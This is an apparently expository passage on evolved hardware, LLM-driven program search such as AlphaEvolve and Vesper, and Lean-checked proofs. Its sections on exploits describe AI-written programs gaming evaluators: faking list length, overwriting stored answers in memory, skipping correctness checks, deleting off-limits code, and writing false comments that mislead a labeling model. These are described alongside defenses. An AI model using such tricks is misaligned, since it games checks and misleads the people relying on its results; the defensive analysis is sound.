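| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible faults |

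The output swapped its high and low states during evolution. This did not lower the score because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference. Thompson had deliberately allowed either version, reasoning that having more acceptable solutions would make one easier to find.

To see which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many as possible constant without changing the circuit's behavior. That left 32 cells, a few of which had no connected path by which to affect the output. Holding one of these few constant badly degraded the circuit, although that cell also carried other signals. Holding the others constant only produced stray pulses or a short delay. Thompson suggested that these cells might act on their neighbors through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

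The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that it had experienced during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped. When cold air from the laboratory windows cooled the chip to 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone became unsteady. Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

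### How much of the mystery remains

The circuit soon became famous. Davidson's magazine article *Creatures from primordial silicon* introduced it as "a lean, mean machine that nobody understands". That was fair at the time, but Thompson and another Sussex researcher, Layzell, later explained much of how it worked.

Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit measures how long each pulse of the input lasts, which is half a millisecond for the lower tone and a twentieth of a millisecond for the higher one. Oddly, all its feedback loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds of the pulse's start and do nothing for the rest of the pulse, yet the output takes the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The researchers checked that the loops were inactive by monitoring power consumption and internal signals. They also built a small detector on the chip to catch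 very short pulses circulating in the loops, but it found none.

When the pulse ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on how long the pulse was. Thompson and Layzell could explain how the rest of the circuit turns this brief difference into a steady output, and they reproduced that step in simulation. They could also explain the role of the unconnected cells. These cells lie on or next to the path of signals whose timing is critical, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip.

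They could not explain what stores the length of the pulse while the circuit is inactive. Neither a full simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart, so the effect must be a property of the original type of chip. They guessed that a slow change of charge in some unintended capacitance was responsible. They could still judge the circuit very unlikely to fail suddenly after a long period of normal operation, because every pulse resets it to the same logic state. Short fitness tests could never have established this.

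Popular accounts of the experiment overstate its results. The published experiment used two plain tones, not the spoken words "go" and "stop" described at the start of Davidson's article. Most of the circuit's five unconnected cells had only a small effect, although some writers say it stopped working without them. Others say the design worked on only one chip, but on another chip of the same type it performed worse without failing completely. Some also say that no human engineer could have used so little silicon. Thompson called it reasonable to claim that a human design would need significantly more, but added that "genius designers" might always prove such claims wrong.

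### The oscillator that was a radio

Commercial FPGAs gave researchers no control over the basic components and little access for test equipment. As an alternative, Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, presented a board with software-controlled switches that connect whatever components the experimenter plugs in. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell used the board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. The circuit had ten transistors and no capacitors, which oscillators normally need for timing.

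Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a reward for oscillation alone gave evolution nothing to start from. Layzell therefore added a shaping reward for the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise:

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here *a* is the average strength of the signal, *f* its average frequency and *k* a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards one close to the target. If the frequency was 60 hertz or less, the circuit scored only *a*. Layzell set that limit so that the circuit could not earn points for picking up the 50-hertz hum of the British mains.

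The evaluation sampled each circuit's output 20 times, a tenth of a millisecond apart, so each score was based on two milliseconds of output. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits had a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to score well.

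Other circuits relied on other equipment in the laboratory. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillated until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. These worked again when Layzell reloaded them, with the soldering iron on or off, as long as the switches were set in the original order.

An engineer who needs an oscillator would call the radio an exploit. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), a magazine feature, distinguishes it from designs that "play within the rules", though it notes that many of those were just as hard to analyze. The radio had failed as an oscillator, but it was a discovery for Bird and Layzell's study of how new senses evolve. They argued that it was only the second device ever to have constructed its own sensor in a way that resembled natural evolution. They said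 a simulation could not have done this, because its programmer has to decide in advance which outside signals can affect the circuit.

### Moving a design somewhere else

A rough way to tell a discovery from an exploit is to see whether it keeps working under new conditions. The ST5 antenna kept working when it went from the simulator to the test chamber and then into orbit. The radio would presumably have lost its signal as soon as somebody switched off the computers. Thompson's circuit falls in between. It was a discovery for someone who wanted to know what evolution can do with silicon, but an exploit of sorts for a manufacturer who wanted a design that would run on every chip.

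But a design can fail under new conditions without being an exploit. The four-armed antenna was useless in the new orbit, but it met all of NASA's original requirements. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in the real oscillators with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. These circuits were too specialized for a product, but they did oscillate. Bird and Layzell compare them to organisms closely adapted to very stable environments.

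Exploits can also keep working in a new environment. Karl Sims's tall creatures scored as fast walkers by falling over, and would do the same in any simulator with gravity. The radio might have passed its test again in a different laboratory full of similar computers. Researchers discovered the exploit by looking at the radio's output for longer in the room where it had evolved.

Testing a design under new conditions is therefore a good way to find out whether it depends on some accident of the original test. It cannot show that the original test measured the wrong thing, and a designer needs other criteria for that. The result is also informative only if someone wants the device to work under the new conditions. Failure under water, for example, would not be a reason to reject the ST5 antenna.

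### Testing on several chips at once

Thompson regarded dependence on one chip as the outstanding problem with unconstrained evolution, and proposed to solve it with a fitness test that scored every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would score worse on the others, but evolution could still use any physical effect that all the chips shared.

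*On Evolvable Hardware*, a survey by Gordon and Bentley, reports that Thompson tried a version of this. He took the final population from the tone experiment and evolved it further on five chips held at the extremes of the conditions the circuits were meant to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the survey gives no guarantee that the circuits would work under every combination of conditions within those limits.

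The ST5 simulations took a similar approach by including random manufacturing errors. In both cases, the designers added the variation they expected to the test and did not change the method. This approach does not always work. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's result with attempts to evolve a small multiplier circuit using only some of its possible inputs. The circuits failed to generalize to the rest, even when the experimenters drew a new set of inputs for every generation.

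Similar problems arise when designs move between a simulator and a real chip. Gordon and Bentley mention analog circuits, evolved in simulation by John Koza and colleagues, that nobody could build because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. Adrian Stoica and colleagues had the opposite problem, with circuits that worked on the chip but not always in software. They responded by testing some candidates in each generation on the chip and others in software. They also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently on the chip than in simulation, to find effects that the simulator leaves out.

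*Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) describes the hypothesis that evolution can in practice produce better designs than conventional methods as still only "a good working one". It describes useful but radically unconventional circuits as "in sight". The evolved hardware that reached space seven years later came from a much more restricted search, through wire shapes that a standard simulator could score.

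### Newer chips

Research on circuits like Thompson's nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the chip. Other manufacturers kept the format of their configuration files secret, so an evolutionary program could not edit them directly. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, avoided this problem by using a cheap modern chip from Lattice, whose file format others had reverse-engineered.

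They first loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of one model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, so even a design not evolved on any particular chip behaved differently from chip to chip. Then they evolved a circuit that was supposed to pulse at a set frequency. The fitness function was 1/|f − n|, where *f* is the target frequency and *n* is the number of pulses counted in one second. A circuit reached the maximum score within 100 generations.

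An oscilloscope showed that its pulses came at irregular intervals, and when Whitley and colleagues kept measuring, the frequency missed the target by up to 100 hertz in either direction. They list several possible causes, including the short test and the shape of the fitness function. The evaluator counted pulses without checking their spacing, so an irregular signal with the right total scored as well as a regular one. Bird and Layzell's formula, by contrast, included a term for steadiness.

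On two other chips of the same model, the circuit produced no output, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz with a different signal. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The output returned when the chip cooled. These results confirm the sensitivity Thompson saw, in a more severe form. They do not replicate the tone discriminator, which Whitley and colleagues were still trying to evolve in 2021.

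More recent work on radio-frequency chips uses a method closer to the one behind the ST5 antenna. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and its collaborators published a way to design the metal structures that guide high-frequency signals on a chip. Engineers usually choose from a set of familiar shapes and adjust the dimensions. Sengupta's group instead trained a neural network to predict how a structure of almost any shape would behave, so a search could test irregular patterns far faster than with a conventional simulator. Some of the resulting designs look random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them, though they can work better than conventional ones. He has also said that human designers still need to correct some of the system's mistakes.

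A learned predictor of this kind can be wrong about shapes unlike those it was trained on, as the imitation of Doom was wrong about unfamiliar ways of moving. An engineer who can't understand a design by looking at it can still run it through a full electromagnetic simulation and measure the finished chip, as the ST5 team did with its antenna.

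## Searching for algorithms and constructions with a scoring program

Many mathematical objects are easier to check than an antenna or a circuit. A computer can confirm that circles fit into a square without overlapping using only their positions and sizes, without a simulator or test chamber. Since 2023, researchers have paired such checking programs with language models that write code. These searches have broken records, including one that had stood for more than 50 years, and have also found many mistakes in the checking programs.

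### Packing 26 circles

A standard test for such systems is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The researcher supplies a description of the problem, an evaluator and a simple starting program. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from its stored programs, favoring high scores.
2. It sends the parent's code to a language model, which returns an edited version.
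3. It runs the new program, which outputs a center (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a radius rᵢ for each circle.
4. The evaluator checks this output and scores it.
5. The system stores the new program with its score, so that it can become a parent too.

The evaluator has to check that every circle lies inside the square,

rᵢ ≤ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ, yᵢ, 1 − yᵢ),

and that the centers of any two circles are at least rᵢ + rⱼ apart. If so, the score is the sum of the radii. It makes no difference whether the program got the circles from a formula, from a simulation of jostling disks or from a list of numbers typed into the code.

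*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains an advantage of editing programs over moving circles directly. The best mathematical objects often have short descriptions in code, while the countless mediocre ones in which a simple search gets stuck may not, so a search among programs tends towards regular structure. The drawback is that one call to a language model takes far more computation than moving a circle.

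Google DeepMind introduced the first well-known system of this kind, FunSearch, in December 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Georgiev and colleagues compare them:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from larger models | None | Yes |
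| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Scores it can optimize | One | Several at once |

For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in what they call *search mode*, where the evolving program is itself a search procedure. It gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best packing so far, and its score is the score of the best packing it finds. One compute-intensive call to the language model can thus start a search that tries millions of packings with little compute. The programs that do well early on tend to explore broadly, while later ones make fine adjustments. The resulting chain of programs can be hard to understand, but the packing it produces is a list of circles that anyone can check.

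In *generalizer mode*, the program has to solve the problem for any size *n*, and it is scored on many sizes. For circles, this would be a rule for placing any number of them. Such a program is harder to find, but it can produce a pattern that somebody can prove. The programs generalized better when the researchers showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small *n*, perhaps because a few small cases leave less to memorize.

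### Records, near misses and failures

FunSearch's best-known discovery is a large cap set, which is a set of points with no three in a line, in a grid where each coordinate has three possible values. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best general method had needed 49. Saving one multiplication matters because the method also applies to large matrices divided into blocks, where it saves multiplying two whole blocks. Other researchers soon found a 48-multiplication method that does not require complex numbers.

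AlphaEvolve also improved a record for the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve did better on this problem when experts posed it as a timed search for improvements than when they asked for the arrangement directly.

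Successes like these show little about how often the method works, so Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some solved and some open, and reported their failures too. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in others. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. They concede that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

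One improvement concerned Kakeya sets over finite fields. In three-dimensional space where each coordinate is a whole number modulo a prime *p*, a Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛

points. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and a less precise remainder, so this was a refinement and not a breakthrough. It did come with certainty, since two other AI systems proved the formula and put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

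In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set matched a published construction almost everywhere. The researchers had not given it that paper, but the underlying language model may well have been trained on it, so it is hard to say how much of the result was discovery. On the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve proposed a complicated construction. The researchers simplified it by hand into a better one, so the credit for the improved bound is theirs.

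Hints helped AlphaEvolve a great deal. On another version of the Nikodym problem, its first results were far from the best known size. After the researchers told it that this size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it eventually found several constructions of that size. It also did much better when the person using it knew the problem's field well. Runs that used only the strongest language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally included a weaker one, which added variety.

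The method struggles when the score doesn't show which failed attempts are closer to success. One of the 67 problems asks for cylinders that all touch each other. The obvious score, the number of touching pairs, rates a nearly successful arrangement no higher than a hopeless one. Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on distances instead, and the search became faster and more successful. The distance score is a shaping reward, with the usual risk of favoring something other than the goal. One mathematician in Bäuerle and colleagues' study wanted partial credit for sets of planes that cut most of the required edges, but worried that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

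Records in this area don't last long. By the time of the 67-problem study, other researchers had already improved on some of the results that AlphaEvolve's developers had announced in May of that year. For the 26 circles, the radii in the best human packing added up to 2.6340, and those in AlphaEvolve's added up to 2.6358. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, May 2026) reached 2.63599 with a system called Vesper.

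Vesper replaces the single call to a language model with a coding agent, which can read files, run its program, see what went wrong and try again before submitting. With the same model and the same budget of 40 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), Vesper produced 452 programs, while OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, produced 1,510 and reached a best score of 2.541. Using more tokens per program worked better here, though this was one problem with two runs per setting.

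### Five exploits and the checks they got past

Georgiev and colleagues also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up. Sometimes a condition had to hold everywhere, but the evaluator tested it only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative. The evaluator can't test every number, so it tests a thousand, and the search finds a function that is positive at all of them but negative somewhere in between.

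The missing check is for negative values between test points. Adding test points narrows the gaps but doesn't close them, whereas a limit on the function's slope can rule out negative values there. If the slope never exceeds *L* in size and the test points are a distance *h* apart, every point is within h/2 of a test point, so the function can't fall more than Lh/2 below its value at that test point. An evaluator that requires a value of at least Lh/2 at every test point therefore rules out negative values everywhere, provided that *L* is a proven limit and not one that the candidate program supplies.

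An evaluator is also safer if it calculates values itself. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) describes a version of the packing problem with equal circles in which the program outputs only the centers, so it can't claim too large a radius. The evaluator then calculates the largest radius that fits, which is the smaller of the shortest distance from a center to the edge of the square and half the shortest distance between two centers.

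A user of AlphaEvolve told Bäuerle and colleagues about a stranger exploit, in which the program created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant. In Python, checking an object's length runs code belonging to that object, so a program that supplies the object can also choose what length is returned. If the score is the number of balls in an arrangement, a list of ten balls can return a length of a thousand. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but this exploit worked because the evaluator didn't check that it had received an ordinary list. A general fix is to have the program write out its result as plain numbers, which the evaluator then reads and counts itself.

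The FunSearch programs that tampered with the stored correct answer exploited memory they shared with the evaluator. A candidate program that runs in the same process as the evaluator may be able to find the correct answer and overwrite it with its own output, so that the comparison succeeds whatever the output was. To prevent this, the evaluator should run the candidate in a separate process that has no access to the answer, and make the comparison after the candidate has finished.

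A memory exploit also undermined the most public claim of this kind. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write code for graphics processors (GPUs), and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times on some operations. People outside the company tested the programs and found that some of the fastest skipped the required computation. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check, along with other loopholes. The company strengthened its evaluator and began revising its paper.

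The evaluator had apparently computed the correct result first and left it in memory, so a program that did no computation could return that result almost immediately. To prevent this, an evaluator can overwrite that memory before the candidate runs, or compute the correct result only afterwards. Somebody should also have checked the code when the speedup was far beyond what the hardware allows.

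The most fully documented exploit involves a memory-saving task. When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules for choosing which tokens to discard. They scored each rule by the model's accuracy on a set of long-prompt tasks after the discarding.

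Two of their runs produced rules that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with nothing discarded. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious, looked at which tokens the rules had kept, and found that they had kept all of them. The original code sorted the tokens so that the *k* most important came last, then returned only those *k*. The language model had deleted the few characters that limited the output to those *k*, so the rules returned every token.

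The evaluator did not compare the number of tokens kept with the number allowed. Poudel and colleagues added that check, and also required that the tokens be distinct and come from the prompt. An output that breaks any of these conditions now counts as invalid instead of getting a low score. With the deleted characters restored, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0.

The rule that the team published scored 84.6 under the same conditions, at least 14 points better than the existing methods it was compared with. The rule is useful, but the automatic search was only partly responsible for it. The researchers had redesigned the task several times after disappointing runs, and the last run started from a program that already scored about 91.2 in a milder test, which the search raised to 91.4.

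### How one exploit takes over

In an evolutionary search, high-scoring programs become parents of new ones, so an exploit in one program also affects what the system tries next. Without this effect, the exploit would do little harm if the researcher could discard the program at the end.

Ishibashi and colleagues give the settings that Vesper shares with OpenEvolve. The system keeps programs in five separate populations, called islands, so that an early success doesn't crowd out every other approach. Each island holds at most five programs. When choosing a parent, the system picks from the top fifth of an island 70% of the time, which is a single program when the island is full. If that program is an exploit, most new programs on the island start from its code. After every 50 programs, the system copies the best ones to neighboring islands, so an exploit can spread there too.

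An honest program may never displace one that exploits the evaluator. In Vesper's runs without protection, the highest recorded score for the 26 circles was above 10¹⁰. In a real packing, the circles don't overlap and their total area is at most 1, so πΣrᵢ² ≤ 1 and the sum of the 26 radii is at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. The evaluator could have rejected the impossible scores with one line of code, but that line would not have caught an exploit that scored 2.64, which would look like a new record.

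In one of Poudel and colleagues' long runs, the search lost a genuine discovery in this way. It started from a poor family of rules and, at step 1,073, reached a rule that scored about 90.7 and used the same three signals as the one they later published. By step 1,264, a new leader had scored 95.6, but the same deletion as before made it keep every token. The search did not retain the earlier rule, and the researchers recovered it from their records.

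This time the deletion was in a part of the program that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention these markers, and the software that applied the edits didn't enforce them. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting any edit outside the permitted section and stating the rule in the prompt.

### A second agent that reads the code

In Vesper, after a program passes the evaluator, a second agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs the agent flags can't become parents. This defense is more general than a check on the output because nobody has to anticipate the particular exploit.

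Ishibashi and colleagues ran Vesper with and without the inspection, using a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model to write the programs. In some runs, the writing agent could consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Share flagged | Best valid score, with inspection | Best valid score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
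| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The inspection kept absurd scores out of the population. Ishibashi and colleagues also write that it raised the stronger model's final score, but their figures don't show this. With inspection, the best valid packing was worse in three of the four comparisons and no better in the fourth. Inspection uses up tokens, and with the stronger model it cut the number of programs by about a quarter. Even with exploits in the population, Vesper found a packing as good as any. It may have done so before the exploits spread, or a capable agent may be able to write a good program from a bad parent. With two runs per setting, the differences may also be due to luck.

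The figures better support the claim that the stronger model wrote more exploits. The weaker model wrote fewer programs, but at a rate of 7.8% its inspected runs should still have contained more than two dozen exploits. In runs without inspection, some of the stronger model's recorded scores were impossible, while none of the weaker model's were. This makes it less likely that the inspector, which was the weaker model in every run, simply missed the weaker model's exploits. Whether this holds for other models and problems is unknown, and nobody has reported how many of the flagged programs were actually exploits.

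An inspector that reads code can also be misled by false comments in it. Dharna and colleagues describe a system for collecting programming puzzles that cover every combination of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labeled the skills each one required. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the writer started adding comments that falsely described simple puzzles as requiring skills such as tree traversal. The labeler repeated these claims, so the collection seemed far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeler the solution without the comments. The same precaution would make sense for an inspector like Vesper's.

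### What the mathematicians said

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. Exploits were a frequent problem. One participant said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes" and get the system to search for what one wants. Another said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating".

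The developers had added two safeguards that act before a run starts. Users can test the evaluator on a small scale and look at pictures of the results, and a critique agent compares the set-up with a list of known exploits. Participants found the critique useful, but new exploits still appeared during the runs. The mathematicians learned to start with a short experiment, correct the evaluator in light of the results, and try again before committing to a run of several days. They rarely read the programs, which could exceed a thousand lines, and relied on the constructions and pictures instead. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, recommend a similar routine after an early AlphaEvolve run in which their metric counted a missing response as a success.

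Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each of three combinatorics problems and used the early ones to close loopholes. One problem was to rebuild a network of points and links from a set of cards, each showing the network with a different point removed. If the points keep the same order on every card, a program can just line up the cards, which defeats the purpose. Bérczi's evaluator therefore shuffled the points on each card separately, repeated this five times for each network, and counted only the worst result.

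The evaluator also had to decide whether two cards showed the same network. Early versions compared quick numerical fingerprints, but different networks can share a fingerprint, so a program might learn to match the fingerprint instead of the network. Bérczi replaced the fingerprints with an exact comparison, which was slower. With this change, AlphaEvolve took about an hour to find a method that rebuilt all 896 test networks of one type. Bérczi only conjectures that every network of this type can be rebuilt from its cards, because no number of successful tests would prove it.

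## Proof checkers and errors in the statement

A proof of Bérczi's conjecture would cover every network, and a computer could check it. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, people write a theorem and its proof as code. A program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from axioms and earlier steps by fixed logical rules. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem holds as written, no matter how strange the method is or whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a blind search.

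Most of Lean lies outside the kernel. This outer part fills in details that the author left out and runs *tactics*, small programs that build parts of a proof. Mistakes there usually do no harm, because the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce. Anyone can also write another kernel and run the same proof through it. The developers of Lean (2026) list four kernels in three programming languages, and point out that a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

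A proof checker comes closer than any other evaluator to having no false acceptances. But it can't check whether the theorem stated in Lean is the one a mathematician wanted proved.

### Proof acceptance as a reward

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems much as AlphaGo learned to play Go. A neural network suggests tactics, and a tree search explores where they lead. The reward depends on completing a proof that Lean accepts, not on the proof's elegance or resemblance to a human argument.

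Such training needs far more formal problems than people had written. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a language model translated about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, into Lean, and that the general training set contained 80 million problems. AlphaProof can also do another round of reinforcement learning on an especially hard problem and variants of it. Together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

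Translation errors probably did little harm during training, because a mistranslated problem is still an exercise in proof and Lean still accepts only valid answers to it. But they matter a great deal when someone wants the original problem solved.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, shows how much a checker can help during the search. On 100 statements, mostly known results and simple tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 22.2% when it wrote each proof in one go. AlphaProof Nexus, which lets the same model revise its work using Lean's feedback and use AlphaProof for intermediate steps, proved 66%. It has also resolved nine of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

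### What Lean checked in 2026

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, did not obviously depend on feedback from a proof checker. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), OpenAI's models generated the final proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed the next day. The dates suggest that Lean confirmed a finished proof rather than guiding the search for it.

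Anthropic's December counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, seems to have come about in the same way. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that a model found the argument, researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers. Andreas Maier reported in December that OpenAI's November result on the fewest operations needed for a Fourier transform also has a Lean proof. That proof doesn't show whether Lean also helped to find the result.

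OpenAI also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can predict infinite speeds. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". The certification guarantees that the formal statement has been proved, so it matters who wrote that statement and when. OpenAI took its statement from the *Formal Conjectures* collection and changed only technical details such as notation. Formal proofs also confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, both using statements already in the collection. Nobody can have adjusted such a statement to fit the proof, although it may still contain an honest mistake.

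### The easy version of Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev of Harmonic gave the company's AI system, Aristotle, a formal version of Erdős problem 124. Aristotle proved it within hours, and Lean accepted the proof. But Erdős had asked the question in two versions, and Aristotle had proved the easier one.

Take the numbers 3, 4 and 7 as bases. The problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once. In general, it allows any finite set of bases *d*₁, …, *d*ᵣ, all at least 3, for which

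1/(*d*₁ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is ½ + ⅓ + ⅙, which is exactly 1.

The versions differ in the smallest powers they allow. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now states both. A 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős and two colleagues starts the powers at *d*ᵏ, where *k* is at least 1, and requires the bases to have no common factor. Two problem collections by Erdős alone, which appeared in 1997, start the powers at *d*⁰, so every base also supplies a 1.

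Those extra 1s allow a short proof. List all the powers in order of size, and suppose that those listed so far add up to *S* and can make every number up to *S*. If the next power, *x*, is at most *S* + 1, then including it makes every number up to *S* + *x* possible. To see that *x* is never too large, let *d*ᵐ be the first power of a base *d* not yet on the list. The listed powers of *d* add up to (*d*ᵐ − 1)/(*d* − 1), and *d*ᵐ is at least *x*, so for all bases together

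*S* ≥ (*x* − 1) · [1/(*d*₁ − 1) + … + 1/(*d*ᵣ − 1)] ≥ *x* − 1.

The process can therefore continue forever. If the powers start at *d* instead of 1, *S* falls short by a fixed amount and the argument fails. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result called Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

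In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, posted on a Lean forum, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs the problems, then called the result a correct proof of a question Erdős had asked, but one about as hard as a competition problem. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it.

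The case resembles the flipped Lego brick because a missing condition let the optimizer satisfy the specification easily. But Aristotle could not tamper with anything, and its proof validly answered a published question. Whether the proof counts as a discovery or an exploit depends on which version of the question Erdős had in mind, and he died before the collections appeared.

The formal statement also had an error. According to *Formal Conjectures*, it included an unintended hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

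### How formal statements go wrong

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that did not have the intended meaning. Most of the errors arose in translation.

| Source of the error | Cases fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | 252 | A definition required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd, including the endless zeros above its highest power |
| A condition the original left unsaid | 23 | A question about sufficiently large numbers became a claim about all numbers |
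| A mistake in the original or in a later retelling | 16 | Erdős problem 728 lacked an upper bound |

The polynomial example is a typical case of a definition that looks right but is useless. Zero is even, so no polynomial could satisfy it. A more technical error affected Erdős problem 274, which asks about dividing a group (a set with a multiplication-like operation) into non-overlapping pieces. The contributor used a ready-made Lean definition of a partition. For subgroups, that definition required only that the pieces *generate* the whole group, meaning that combining their elements produces the rest. It did not require every element to lie in one of the pieces.

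Problem 728 shows how trivial a literal answer can be. For given positive constants ε and *C*, it asked for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* and *b* greater than ε*n*, such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! and *a* + *b* exceeds *n* + *C* log *n*. If ε is below 1, setting *a* and *b* both equal to a large *n* meets every condition, because both products are then *n*!*n*!. The corrected problem also requires *a* + *b* to be less than *n* + *C*′ log *n* for a second constant *C*′, which excludes this answer when *n* is large. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle then proved a version with both bounds. Mathematicians regard Problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that AI resolved fully autonomously.

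Some problems ask for a value as well as a proof, which creates another loophole. Suppose the solver must fill in the gap in "1 / 2 * 2 = ?". By default, Lean uses both sides of the equation to determine the type of number involved. The solver can therefore answer 1, as a fraction, or 0, as a whole number, because whole-number division rounds ½ down to 0. The collection's maintainers now fix the type of the answer in advance, but they note that Lean can't check whether an answer is meaningful. For example, a solver asked for the smallest number with some property might define its answer as "the smallest number with that property".

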